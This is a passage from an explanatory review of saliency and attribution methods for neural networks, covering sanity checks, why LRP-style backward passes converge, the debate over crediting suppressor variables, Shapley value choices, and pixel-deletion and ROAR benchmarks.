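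These comparisons depend on how one measures the similarity of pictures, so Sixt and colleagues added a measure of the backward pass itself, called cosine similarity convergence. They replace the relevance at some layer with a random vector, send it down through the remaining layers, and repeat this with a second random vector. At each layer they record the cosine of the angle between the two results. A cosine of 1 means that the results point in the same direction, so the relevance from higher layers no longer affects the pattern.

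Five random vectors per image gave 1,000 paths per method. Every modified rule except DeepLIFT and the z-rule converged to a cosine of at least 0.99, although LRP with α = 5 and β = 4 converged less strongly on VGG-16. The z-plus rule and PatternNet were among the fastest to converge. PatternAttribution was slower, but the remaining difference still shrank exponentially. In the CIFAR-10 network, which has only six layers, the median cosine for the z-plus rule exceeded 0.999999.

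### Why the backward pass converges

The z-plus rule multiplies the relevance of each layer by a matrix. Column j contains the shares of neuron j's relevance that go to each neuron below it. These shares are never negative, and they add up to 1. The map for a whole network is the product of these matrices, one per layer, applied to the vector that selects the output.

Suppose every layer has two neurons, and each neuron passes two thirds of its relevance to one neuron in the layer below and one third to the other. The matrix is then [[2, 1], [1, 2]] divided by 3. Dividing by 3 doesn't change any angles, so the products in the table omit it. The middle columns show where one unit of relevance ends up if it starts at the first or the second neuron.

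| Layers | Product | Starting at the first neuron | Starting at the second neuron | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [[2, 1], [1, 2]] | (0.67, 0.33) | (0.33, 0.67) | 0.80 |
| 2 | [[5, 4], [4, 5]] | (0.56, 0.44) | (0.44, 0.56) | 0.976 |
| 3 | [[14, 13], [13, 14]] | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) | 0.997 |

After three layers, it hardly matters which neuron the relevance came from, because the columns of the matrix product are becoming multiples of each other. A matrix with that property has rank 1 and maps every vector onto the same line. Only the length and sign of the result can vary, and scaling a heat map for display removes the length.

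Each column of a product AB is a weighted sum of the columns of A, with weights taken from a column of B. If B has no negative entries, these sums lie inside the cone spanned by the columns of A. The widest angle between columns therefore cannot grow, and it shrinks when B mixes the columns enough. The identity matrix does no mixing, so it leaves every angle unchanged. Sixt and colleagues exclude such cases from their theorem by requiring that the matrices approach a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are at right angles. They also simulated products of random non-negative matrices with the layer sizes of VGG-16. After seven multiplications, the columns were identical up to the precision of the computer.

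Negative entries can prevent convergence, but don't always. The matrix [[1, −1], [1, 1]] rotates vectors by 45 degrees and stretches them, so its columns stay at right angles in every power. The columns of [[2, −1], [−1, 2]] have cosines of −0.80, −0.976 and −0.997 in the first three powers, so they approach a single line just as fast as before. This helps explain why LRP with α = 2 and β = 1, which passes on negative relevance, also converged.

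Convolutional layers converge more slowly than dense ones because each neuron spreads relevance only over a small patch. This affects the common practice of using the z-rule in the dense layers and an alpha-beta rule in the convolutional ones. On VGG-16, randomizing the dense layers mostly changes how strongly each area of these maps lights up. The dense layers can't change which details appear within an area. ResNet-50 also converges across the whole image, because its last convolutional layers work on a grid of only 7 × 7 positions, and a few 3 × 3 filters cover almost all of it.

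A converged map can still show an object clearly, but it contains little information from the last layers, where the network combines features into a decision. Sixt and colleagues think this may be harmless in some applications, such as LRP maps of brain scans from Alzheimer's patients, because local features predict the disease and the scans contain little conflicting evidence. The loss is more serious for a photograph of a cat and a dog when the user wants to know what supported each class.

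### PatternNet, PatternAttribution and DeepLIFT

PatternNet can have negative entries, so it needs a different explanation, which comes from power iteration. This standard method for finding the direction in which data vary most starts with any vector, multiplies it by the covariance matrix, rescales it and repeats. A neuron's pattern is Cov(x)w, rescaled, which is the result of one step of power iteration starting from the neuron's weights, w.

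A single step already makes the directions for different neurons more similar. The previous section's two neurons, which copy correlated inputs, have weight vectors at right angles, but their patterns, (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), have a cosine similarity of 0.80.

Sixt and colleagues assessed the strength of this effect in VGG-16 using the singular values of each layer's pattern matrix, which measure how much the matrix stretches vectors along its main directions. In almost every layer, the largest singular value was more than six times the second largest, so a product of these matrices is quickly dominated by one direction.

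PatternAttribution multiplies each pattern entry by the matching weight, so the argument no longer applies. Sixt and colleagues could not use the known results on entry-by-entry products to prove that the method must converge, and offered measurements instead. The largest singular value stood out more in the products of weights and patterns than in the weights alone, and in some layers the dominant directions of neighbouring matrices lined up in a way that reinforced the effect. The researchers acknowledge that these results came from a single set of fitted patterns. Together with the convergence measurements, the results are good evidence that PatternAttribution loses information about the later layers of VGG-16, but they don't show that this must happen in every network.

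DeepLIFT keeps positive and negative relevance in two separate streams. It avoids the problem because negative weights move relevance from one stream to the other. When Sixt and colleagues removed only this exchange, each stream behaved like a product of non-negative matrices, and the altered method converged. This is the most direct evidence for their explanation, since a single change caused a method that had passed the test to fail it.

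### Does a signal method have to pass?

Sixt and colleagues remark that a method meant to recover the signal, such as PatternNet, might even be expected to converge to a single direction, the signal's. This affects how to read their results.

Whether this is a good defense of PatternNet depends on the direction it converges to. In the two-input model, multiplying the filter once by the covariance matrix, [[2, 1], [1, 1]], gives the signal direction, (1, 0), as in the previous section. Multiplying again gives (2, 1), then (5, 3), and the direction approaches roughly (1, 0.62). The inputs vary most in this direction, which mixes signal with distractor. The comparison is loose because a deep network has a different covariance matrix in each layer, but it shows that convergence alone doesn't mean a method has found the signal, especially when the distractor is strong.

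The remark does reflect a real difference between signal and attribution methods. Suppose a classifier has two opposite scores, y for one class and −y for the other. For y = 0.5, the signal is (0.5, 0) whichever score is explained, because the same part of the input varies with both. The ideal attribution is (0.5, 0) for the first score and (−0.5, 0) for the second. A correct signal map may therefore stay the same in the random-logit test, but a correct attribution map has to change.

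Random weights also affect signals less than they affect filters. If the filter (1, −1) becomes (0, 1), the output changes from y to e, and the correct signal direction changes from (1, 0) to (1, 1). The cosine between the two filters is −0.71, while the cosine between the two signal directions is 0.71. The covariance of the data shapes both patterns, so they should be somewhat similar even with a perfect estimator. The patterns also have to be refitted after the randomisation, because the old ones were fitted to the original weights.

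Signal and attribution methods therefore need different pass criteria. A near-perfect match between the maps for two classes is strong evidence against PatternAttribution, which is meant to divide up a particular score, but weaker evidence against PatternNet, which is a signal method. A more informative test for signal methods would be to simulate data with a known signal and check whether the estimate follows the signal of the new output.

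### Disputes about what the tests prove

The earliest criticism addressed an earlier workshop version of the work, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), in which Adebayo and three co-authors reported that random and trained networks produce similar explanations. In a note on that paper, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) traced the finding for Integrated Gradients on MNIST to two choices in the analysis.

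The first choice was to take absolute values, which treats evidence for a class and evidence against it alike. The second was to include the black pixels. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients always gives a black pixel a score of zero, and nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black. Two maps with that many zeros in the same places have a high rank correlation whatever the network does. Sundararajan and Taly showed that two random positive vectors reach a correlation above 0.8 when half their entries are zero in the same places.

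The correlation between the maps of the trained and randomised networks fell to 0 when the scores kept their signs. It levelled off at about 0.4 when the comparison used absolute values and left out black pixels. That is what one would expect from the input alone, since multiplying the same images by unrelated random vectors gave an average correlation of 0.424. The total of the scores also approached zero as the network became random, but this change isn't visible in a heat map scaled to its own maximum.

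The later paper, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reports correlations both with and without signs, and Adebayo and colleagues say that it addresses these concerns. By then the two sides largely agreed that the numbers Integrated Gradients returns depend on the weights, and that an unsigned picture of them mostly shows the input. Sundararajan and Taly accept that people look at pictures, and they call for more work on how to draw them. They also say they haven't shown the method to be trustworthy.

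Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object to the images used in the test. An MNIST picture contains only a digit, so a map for a random network may highlight the digit, as will a correct map for a trained network. The two maps are then similar even if the method is sound. The task is a confounder because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the test uses. Yona and Greenfeld therefore propose comparing trained and random networks on several tasks, including artificial ones designed so that the correct map differs from a random network's map.

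In one of their tasks, half the digits were missing their lower half, and the network had to detect which ones. In another, some images contained a rectangle or a circle besides the digit. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the added shape, each with 99% accuracy. A third task paired two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the photograph from a fixed group of five classes. A ResNet-18 reached about 77% accuracy on these pairs. In the last two tasks, both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the relevant object for trained networks, and the maps for random networks looked clearly different. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that both methods pass the test, and that the test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

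This shows that Guided Backpropagation maps depend on at least some of the weights, a dependence that the bug in the original code had partly hidden. Yona and Greenfeld replaced the whole network at once, so the change in the maps could have come from the early layers alone. The failure that Sixt and colleagues found concerns the later layers, and detecting it requires randomising those layers separately or explaining a different output of the same network. Yona and Greenfeld also judged the maps by looking at examples, a practice the tests were designed to replace.

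Sixt and colleagues also blame single-object images, but for the opposite problem. They think these images hid the insensitivity of many methods for years, because a map that ignores the class looks fine when there is only one object to highlight. The two complaints are compatible, and both are reasons to use images with several objects.

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, Binder and colleagues (2022) criticise tests that randomise the weights from the top layer down. One difficulty is that while only the upper layers are random, the activations below them don't change. Many methods multiply these activations by a value passed down from the layers above, so the calculation for the input (0.6, 0.1) applies here too. An activation six times as large as another will usually keep the larger absolute score under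 random weights. Some similarity between the explanations before and after randomisation is therefore correct, because a strongly active neuron does contribute a lot to most outputs, including random ones.

A useless method can also get a perfect result. A program that returned fresh random noise for every image would produce maps with a similarity of about zero, and would look more sensitive to the weights than any real method. So the tests can't rank the methods that pass. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* presents the check as a necessary condition that even the simplest method should meet, and Adebayo and colleagues describe their paper as a step towards better evaluation rather than a verdict on existing methods. They recommend rejecting a method if it is insensitive to changes that matter for the task. By that standard, near-identical maps for different classes would rule out a method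 for explaining why the network chose one class over another, but not necessarily for other purposes.

### How researchers use the test now

The test is now a standard diagnostic, and its details vary from paper to paper. In their 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey list failed sanity checks among the common failures of attribution methods, along with sensitivity to the baseline and disagreement between methods.

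In *Sanity Checks for Explanation Uncertainty*, Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye (2024) adapt both tests to explanations that include an uncertainty estimate. They run a network many times with random parts switched off and record the average map and how much the maps vary. They conclude that Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients both pass on CIFAR-10. With random labels, the average map had an SSIM with the original of 0.252 for Guided Backpropagation and 0.401 for Integrated Gradients.

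Guided Backpropagation thus passed a test that it had failed in 2018, probably because Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye randomised the weights starting from the input. The early layers shape the Guided Backpropagation picture most, so it changes at the first step. Two papers can therefore report opposite results for the same method without contradicting each other, if one starts randomising at the output and the other at the input.

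*Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, January 2026) shows how much the choice of similarity measure can matter. The paper rewrites a trained ReLU network as the difference of two networks whose weights are all non-negative, based on the identity ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b. SplitLRP then applies layer-wise relevance propagation to the pair, while SplitCAM applies an existing method that combines activations with gradients. For the sanity check, Zimmermann and Loho randomised only the last three layers of VGG-16 and compared the maps before and after. Lower similarity values mean greater sensitivity to the weights.

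| Method | HOG similarity | Rank correlation with signs | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.188 | 0.416 | 0.353 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.303 | 0.102 | 0.584 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.365 | 0.274 | 0.716 |
| DeConvNet | 0.985 | 0.999 | 0.481 |
| SplitLRP, four versions | 0.994 to 0.998 | 0.999 to 1.000 | 0.446 to 0.562 |
| SplitCAM, six versions | 0.724 to 0.804 | 0.096 to 0.729 | 0.148 to 0.319 |

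SplitLRP stayed almost unchanged by two of the three measures. By SSIM, it changed about as much as Integrated Gradients, and DeepLIFT looks like the least sensitive method in the table. Rank correlations of 0.999 and above are hard to dismiss, since they mean that randomising the last three layers left the order of the scores almost intact. Zimmermann and Loho accept that SplitLRP is insensitive, and write that SplitCAM and a related method show much lower similarities than all the baselines. That is true for SSIM, but by HOG similarity SplitCAM changed less than most of the baselines.

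Zimmermann and Loho attribute SplitLRP's insensitivity to the non-negative weights, which make gradients grow so large in a deep network that changes in the last layers hardly matter. The rank-1 argument gives a closely related reason. When weights and activations are non-negative, so is every share of relevance, and the backward pass should converge as it does under the z-plus rule. Their results fit this explanation, because the version of SplitLRP that stops at the highest layer, and so passes through the fewest matrices, was the most sensitive of the four.

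That same version was good at finding objects. Its highest score fell inside the labelled object in 87% of the test images, compared with 68% for ordinary LRP traced back to the input and 46% for random scores. Zimmermann and Loho cite the criticisms of top-down randomisation and use the sanity check only to complement such measurements.

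## Should an input that only cancels noise count as important?

In the two-input model, the ideal attribution scores the second coordinate zero, although the model uses that coordinate and makes larger errors without it. Kindermans and colleagues define attribution so that this score is zero, but other researchers would call that a mistake. Much of the comparison between methods depends on who is right, because a non-zero score for a suppressor variable is an error only on the first view.

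One side holds that an important feature must have a statistical association with the target. Wilming and colleagues write the criterion as

X_j is important ⇒ X_j and Y are not independent

where X_j is a feature and Y is the target. The arrow runs only one way, so the criterion forbids credit for unassociated features but never requires credit for associated ones. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness*, call methods that break it "suppressor attributors". Gjølbye and colleagues describe the resulting scores as false positives.

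The other side holds that an explanation should describe what the model does with its inputs, so an input matters if changing it changes the output, whatever its role in the data.

### The best weights for a suppressor

Wilming and colleagues studied a classification problem small enough to solve exactly. The label z is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the two features are

x₁ = z + η₁ and x₂ = η₂

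The noise terms η₁ and η₂ follow bell curves with standard deviations s₁ and s₂, and their correlation is c. The second feature is a suppressor, useful only because it helps to predict the noise in the first. The best prediction of η₁ from η₂ is (c s₁/s₂) η₂, and the best classifier subtracts it:

f(x) = x₁ − (c s₁/s₂) x₂

The optimal weights are therefore proportional to (1, −c s₁/s₂). The noise that remains after the subtraction is independent of x₂, so x₂ cannot be used to reduce it further.

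With c = 0.8 and both standard deviations equal to 1, the weights are (1, −0.8), or about (0.78, −0.62) when rescaled to length 1. Subtracting 0.8 times the second feature reduces the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to 0.6. Accuracy rises from 84% with the first feature alone to 95% with both.

The output of this classifier is the label plus the remaining noise, so across the data it is also independent of x₂, even though the model takes x₂ as an input for every prediction. Haufe and colleagues think that such cases challenge the idea of a model "using" a feature.

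### Which methods give the suppressor credit?

The input (1.8, 1) has the label 1, with noise of 0.8 in its first component and 1 in its second. The output is 1.8 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.

| Method | What it measures | Result for x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | slope of the output | −0.8 |
| Integrated Gradients from zero | average slope times distance | −0.8 |
| Nearest counterfactual | smallest change that reaches the decision boundary | raise x₂ by 0.49 and lower x₁ by 0.61 |
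| Permutation importance | increase in squared error after shuffling the feature | 1.28 |
| Pattern | covariance between feature and output | 0 |
| PatternAttribution | weight times pattern | 0 |
| FIRM | variation of the average output with the feature | 0 |

Wilming and colleagues derived such results for any correlation. LIME behaves like the gradient, because the weights of its local linear model are roughly proportional to the gradient here. Partial dependence plots also behave like the gradient. They show the average output when one feature is set to a chosen value and the others vary independently of it. M-plots behave like the pattern, and they average the output only over data points that actually have the chosen value.

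The two kinds of plot show why the methods disagree. Raising x₂ by 1 with x₁ fixed lowers the output by 0.8. But in the real data, points with x₂ higher by 1 also have x₁ higher by 0.8 on average, and the two changes cancel. A method gives the suppressor x₂ zero importance if it measures how the output varies with x₂ across the real data.

Wilming and colleagues attribute the zeros to the methods' use of statistics from the training data. That can't be the whole reason, because permutation importance uses the data too and still gives x₂ a nonzero score. Shuffling x₂ lowers the accuracy to 78%, which is worse than the accuracy of a model trained without it. Tests that judge an explanation by removing important features will therefore give a method a better score for highlighting the suppressor.

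Shapley values may or may not count a noise-cancelling input as important, depending on the value function v(S), which assigns a worth to each set S of known features. The table uses the same model and, in the first two rows, the same input.

| Value function | First feature | Suppressor |
|---|---|---|
| Average output, unknown features drawn independently (marginal) | 1.80 | −0.80 |
| Average output, unknown features drawn to fit the known ones (conditional) | 1.13 | −0.13 |
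| R² of a model refitted for each set of features | 0.62 | 0.12 |
| R² divided up within one fixed model | 0.74 | 0 |

R² is the share of the target's variance that a model explains. Its two versions describe the model across the whole dataset, so their scores add up to 0.74 rather than to the output, which is 1.

The conditional version accounts for the correlation but still doesn't give zero. When x₂ is added first, the expected output stays at its average of 0. When x₂ is added after x₁, the expected output falls from 1.25 to 1, and averaging over both orders gives −0.13. In the refitted version, adding x₂ to x₁ raises R² from 0.50 to 0.74, and x₂ is credited with half of that increase. Only the last version gives zero, because it multiplies each feature's weight by that feature's covariance with the target, which is zero for x₂.

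### What people want from an explanation

Haufe and colleagues defend the criterion by considering what people use explanations for. One use is checking a model against expert knowledge. A radiologist may trust a cancer diagnosis if the heat map marks tissue that looks cancerous, and reject it if the map marks tissue with no known link to cancer. If the model uses the second kind of tissue only to remove noise, rejecting the diagnosis would be a mistake.

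The same problem arises when a regulator checks whether a hiring model uses a protected attribute, such as sex. Suppose two groups perform equally well on the job, but one scores higher on an aptitude test for reasons unrelated to job performance. An accurate model uses the attribute to subtract this advantage, which makes its output independent of group membership. If the regulator sees the attribute's non-zero attribution score and has the attribute removed, the advantage returns to the output.

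In scientific discovery, researchers look for features worth investigating further. If a suppressor is marked as important, they can end up studying a gene or a brain region with no relation to the disease. The case for the criterion is clearest here, because the researchers want to learn about the world and the model is only a tool for doing so.

People also use explanations to choose interventions. Haufe and colleagues point out that a suppressor often can't change alone. In the two-input example, a change in the disturbance e changes both inputs and leaves the output unchanged. Editing only the second input would change the output but not the true y. The criterion rules out this mistake but not a related one. A symptom is associated with a disease, but suppressing the symptom needn't cure the disease.

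Investigators looking for confounders have to distinguish them from suppressors, because the two have different consequences. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs after adding a watermark to 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures. The networks scored 0.92 on pictures watermarked in similar proportions, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, but only 0.79 when the watermark was equally common in both classes. A suppressor has no association with the class to lose in such a change. The association criterion can't distinguish a confounder from a genuine sign of the class, however, because both are associated with it, so an investigator still has to find out how the data arose.

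In a later version of their paper, Haufe and colleagues accept that some people want a different answer. A developer may want a list of every feature the model uses so they can remove the rest, and that list should include suppressors. Haufe and colleagues call the criterion necessary for the purposes they discuss, and acknowledge that there can be several notions of a correct explanation. Their position is therefore narrower than the phrase "false positive" suggests.

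### The case for truth to the model

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) distinguishes a feature of a real object from the number entered into the algorithm, though the two usually have the same name. The real features may cause each other or be effects of the target. The entered numbers cause the algorithm's output, and nothing else needs to be known about their causal relations.

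To find the influence of some inputs, one sets them to chosen values and leaves the others at their usual distribution. The average output is then

E[output | do(X_T = x_T)] = E[f(x_T, X_rest)]

where X_T are the inputs that someone sets and "do" marks an intervention, as opposed to an observation. The right-hand side is the marginal value function, so Shapley values based on it are also called interventional. SHAP's inventors had presented it as a convenient approximation to the conditional one. Janzing and colleagues argue that it was the right choice all along, and that attempts to improve the approximation made SHAP worse.

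Their example is a model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ that ignores its second input. The two inputs are always equal, and are 0 or 1 with equal probability. At (1, 1), the output exceeds its average by 0.5. Marginal Shapley values are (0.5, 0), while conditional ones are (0.25, 0.25), which gives half the credit to the ignored input because knowing x₂ reveals x₁.

Janzing and colleagues also ran simulations with linear models, in which the marginal values had much smaller errors. This result adds little to the argument because the researchers defined an input's correct contribution as its weight times its distance from its mean, which is its marginal Shapley value in a linear model.

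Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, accept this reasoning only for some purposes. When a bank refuses someone a loan, they think the explanation should describe the bank's model. They trained a model of loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and replaced up to ten of them, in that order, with their average values. The marginal ranking reduced the predicted risk much faster. It had to, because in their model a feature's marginal score is the change in the log-odds of default that this replacement causes. The experiment also assumes that applicants can change one feature without affecting the others, which is the assumption Haufe and colleagues object to.

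Chen and colleagues prefer conditional Shapley values for biology. They took measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of those genes. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Ranking genes by conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 than ranking by marginal ones, because conditional values spread credit to correlated genes that the lasso left out. Fitting a model that itself spreads weight across correlated genes had a similar benefit and took seconds, whereas preparing the conditional calculation took six hours.

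Their "true to the data" is not the association criterion, though the names invite confusion. The suppressor and the ignored copy separate the positions.

| Method | Suppressor that the model uses | Copy that the model ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal Shapley values | non-zero | zero |
| Conditional Shapley values | non-zero | non-zero |
| Pattern | zero | non-zero |
| PatternAttribution, linear model | zero | zero |

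The association criterion rules out the first two methods because they credit the suppressor, but it allows credit for the copy. PatternAttribution credits a feature only if the model uses it and it varies with the output. It therefore gives no credit where either side forbids it, but a user cannot tell a suppressor from an input that the model ignores, because neither gets credit.

Chen and colleagues report the common objection that marginal values test the model on impossible inputs, such as (1, 0) when the two inputs are always equal. Haufe and colleagues likewise doubt that the model's behaviour on such inputs helps anyone understand it. The objection has some force for ordinary predictions, but a broken sensor produces such inputs. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice of value function as a source of controversy.

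### Two kinds of relevance

Brain researchers had met this problem earlier and could keep both answers by defining relevance separately for two kinds of model. Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015), in *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, compare encoding models, which predict brain activity from an experimental condition, with decoding models, which predict the condition from brain activity. A feature is relevant for encoding if it is associated with the condition on its own, and relevant for decoding if it still helps to identify the condition when all the other features are known.

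What either kind of relevance shows about causes depends on the experiment. If researchers choose a stimulus at random and then record the brain, a feature associated with the stimulus must be an effect of it. If they record the brain before a response, such as a movement, an associated feature may be a cause of the response, or the two may share a hidden cause. Decoding relevance alone doesn't establish an effect or a cause in either setting. Combining the two gives more:

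| Relevant for encoding | Relevant for decoding | Random stimulus | Later response |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | effect of the stimulus | possibly a cause |
| yes | no | indirect effect | not a direct cause |
| no | yes | provides context | provides context |
| no | no | neither effect nor context | neither cause nor context |

A suppressor belongs in the third row. Weichwald and colleagues call it a feature that "provides brain state context", and they consider it useful that decoding models can reveal such features. They attribute the errors to careless interpretation. They applied the rules to scalp recordings from 18 people told either to rest or to plan a reaching movement. Under the rules, some activity in higher brain areas, such as the precuneus, appeared to respond to the instruction only through other brain processes, a finding that neither type of model could have produced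 alone.

In the linear case, Haufe's pattern formula makes the combination easy by turning a decoding model into an encoding model. If all the variables are jointly normally distributed, a researcher can fill in both columns of the table after fitting a single model.

The rules assume that causally linked features also show a statistical association, which is not always true. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are independent coin flips and Y is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. Each flip alone gives no information about Y, but together they determine it. The association criterion would rule out both, although researchers hope explanations will uncover such combinations.

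Now suppose that Y and X₂ are the independent flips, and X₁ is 1 when they differ. X₂ is then a suppressor that scrambles Y's effect on X₁. The same four combinations occur at the same frequencies as in the first version, so the best model is also the same. No method that uses only the data and the model can determine whether X₂ helps to cause Y or just disturbs a measurement of it.

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, conclude that explanations need causal knowledge. They agree that the association of single features is not enough, which is a notable step from within the camp that proposed the criterion. Their method is a version of Shapley values that predicts the target itself and measures each feature's contribution after setting the other features instead of observing them:

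E[Y | X_j, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

Setting a feature cuts its links to whatever normally causes it, so the feature no longer creates an association between a suppressor and the target. The method requires knowing the causal structure, or estimating it under further assumptions. It also needs new models for every combination of features, and it doesn't apply directly to pixels, whose meaning changes from image to image.

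### One model, two readers

Martin and Haufe's main example can test both positions. A doctor measures blood glucose to diagnose diabetes, but the patients have eaten breakfast. In the simulation, glucose follows

G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + U

where C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast, in grams, Y is 1 for patients with diabetes and 0 for others, and U is noise with a standard deviation of 10. Breakfasts average 60 grams and 15% of patients have diabetes. The breakfast record works as a noise probe, since it measures only the disturbance and is independent of the disease. The best model computes the log-odds of diabetes, the logarithm of the probability of having it divided by the probability of not having it, as about 0.4G − 0.16C − 43.7.

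A healthy patient eats 110 grams at breakfast and has a glucose level of 129. The model correctly predicts a risk near zero. On the log-odds scale, the marginal Shapley values are 5.6 for glucose and −8 for breakfast. A doctor who reads these values as evidence about disease will conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes, when it only explains the high glucose. The association criterion assigns breakfast a value of zero, which is the better answer for this doctor.

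Another healthy patient eats 60 grams at breakfast and has a glucose level of 109, but a fault makes the breakfast record read 0. The estimated risk jumps from near zero to about 47%. The marginal Shapley values are −2.4 for glucose and 9.6 for breakfast, so a technician could use them to find the faulty record. PatternAttribution would assign the whole output to glucose, the one correct measurement, and zero to breakfast, which would be a serious omission because the breakfast record caused the error.

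The model can go wrong when the probe does not match the disturbance, but the absence of a disturbance does no harm by itself. If a patient fasts and the record correctly reads 0, the model has nothing to subtract and works as well as before. The watermark experiment is consistent with this. Clark and colleagues trained networks with the watermark on half the pictures of each class, and these networks scored 0.89 both on similar pictures and on pictures without the watermark, though it is unclear how much they used the watermark to cancel anything.

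Causal knowledge doesn't remove the conflict between the two readings. For the first patient, a glucose level of 129 alone leaves the risk at 15%, and the breakfast record then lowers it to nearly zero. Conditional Shapley values for the probability of disease give each feature −0.075, which accounts for the whole drop of 0.15. Martin and Haufe's proposed version gives glucose −0.075 and breakfast 0, which leaves half the drop unexplained. It would also give the faulty record 0, because breakfast is unrelated to who has diabetes.

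The doctor therefore needs the input's association with the disease, which is zero, while the technician needs its effect on the model's output, which is −0.16 per gram. Weichwald and colleagues call such features "context". From that label, the doctor would know not to read the record as a symptom, and the technician would know to keep checking it.

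## Which methods do better in tests, and why do the tests disagree?

Researchers test explanation methods using different rules for deciding which maps are good. Some researchers delete the pixels that a map ranks highest and measure how much worse the model gets. Others build images in which they know which pixels are associated with the class, or check whether the map marks the object that a question is about. These rules produce contradictory rankings. For example, Integrated Gradients did worse than random scores in one well-known test and came near the top in another.

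### Deleting the highest-ranked patches

Kindermans and colleagues tested their signal estimators on VGG-16 with ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. They divided each photograph into patches of 9 × 9 pixels and ranked the patches by the sum of the attributions in each. At each of 100 steps, they replaced the highest-ranked remaining patch with its mean colour and recorded the probability that the network gave to the photograph's original class. The faster this probability falls, the better the ranking. A hundred patches cover about 16% of a photograph, so the test evaluates only the top of each ranking.

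PatternAttribution, which uses the two-component estimator, reduced the network's confidence fastest by a large margin. The identity estimator came next, slightly ahead of the filter-based one. The linear estimator did poorly, beating only a random order. Kindermans and colleagues published these results as curves, without scores.

The linear estimator's result is surprising because it removed far more correlation than the filter-based estimator in the ρ measurements. But ρ is measured for each neuron separately, while a heat map depends on all the layers together. The linear estimator was weakest in the dense layers, where the backward pass begins, so its errors there may have carried into all the layers below.

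This test compared PatternAttribution with only a few other methods. They included the identity estimator, which corresponds to gradient times input, and the filter-based estimator, which corresponds to the w²-rule. The test left out Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. It also left out PatternNet, because it sorts patches by their attributions and PatternNet doesn't produce any.

Still, the design of the test doesn't favour PatternAttribution. Suppose y = 0.5 and e = −0.8 in the two-input model, so the input is (−0.3, −0.8) and the output is 0.5. The ideal attribution is (0.5, 0), so the test deletes the first coordinate first. Setting it to its mean of 0 raises the output to 0.8. Gradient times input gives (−0.3, 0.8), so the test deletes the second coordinate first, and the output falls to −0.3. In any linear model, the fall in the output after a deletion equals the feature's marginal Shapley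 value, so no ranking can beat one based on those values, which give credit to suppressors. PatternAttribution's win on VGG-16 is therefore better evidence than a win in a test built around its own definition of signal.

### Retraining after deletion

Blanking out patches of a photograph may lower a network's confidence because the patches hid something important, or because the training data contained nothing like the altered picture. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large the second effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour. A ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% on the intact photographs to 0.5% on the damaged ones. New networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, so much of the information was still there, but the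 original network couldn't use it.

In their test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), they therefore trained a new network after every deletion. They computed a map for every training and test image, replaced the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the mean colour, and trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on the result. They judged a map to be better if the new network was less accurate. They tested 18 estimators on ImageNet, a set of bird photographs and a set of food photographs, and trained five networks for each combination. For comparison, they also ranked pixels at random and with a Sobel filter, a simple edge detector.

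Gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than the random ranking, on every dataset and at every level of deletion. They also did no better than the edge detector. The differences between the three were small, and at 90% deletion on ImageNet their accuracies were within 3.62 percentage points of each other. Hooker and colleagues describe Guided Backpropagation as a signal method and Integrated Gradients as an attribution method, but warn against treating either as representative. They didn't test PatternNet or PatternAttribution, although Kindermans was one of the researchers.

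Two methods, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared maps of 15 noisy copies of an image, and VarGrad takes the variance of those maps. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages without squaring, did worse than random. Squaring a single map, without noisy copies, raised all three basic methods slightly above random. Squaring turns large negative scores into large positive ones, so the poor results probably came in part from ranking pixels by signed score, which puts the strongest evidence against a class last.

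Hooker and colleagues also tried keeping the highest-ranked pixels and deleting the rest. The methods scored almost the same, so a good result in this kind of test is weaker evidence for a method than a good result in ROAR.

To justify retraining, Hooker and colleagues used an artificial dataset with 16 features. Four features contain the signal, and all 16 contain the same distractor at different strengths, so the other 12 are suppressors. When they deleted these 12 first, the original model quickly became less accurate. A retrained model lost no accuracy until they started deleting the four features with signal, because four features are enough to cancel one distractor.

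The original model relied on the 12 features, so the first result is correct for the technician in the previous section. Hooker and colleagues treat it as a mistake because the features are uninformative. Retraining removes the effect of unfamiliar images but changes what the test measures. *GANMEX* (2020) notes that deletion without retraining measures one particular model, while ROAR is more informative about the key features of the dataset.

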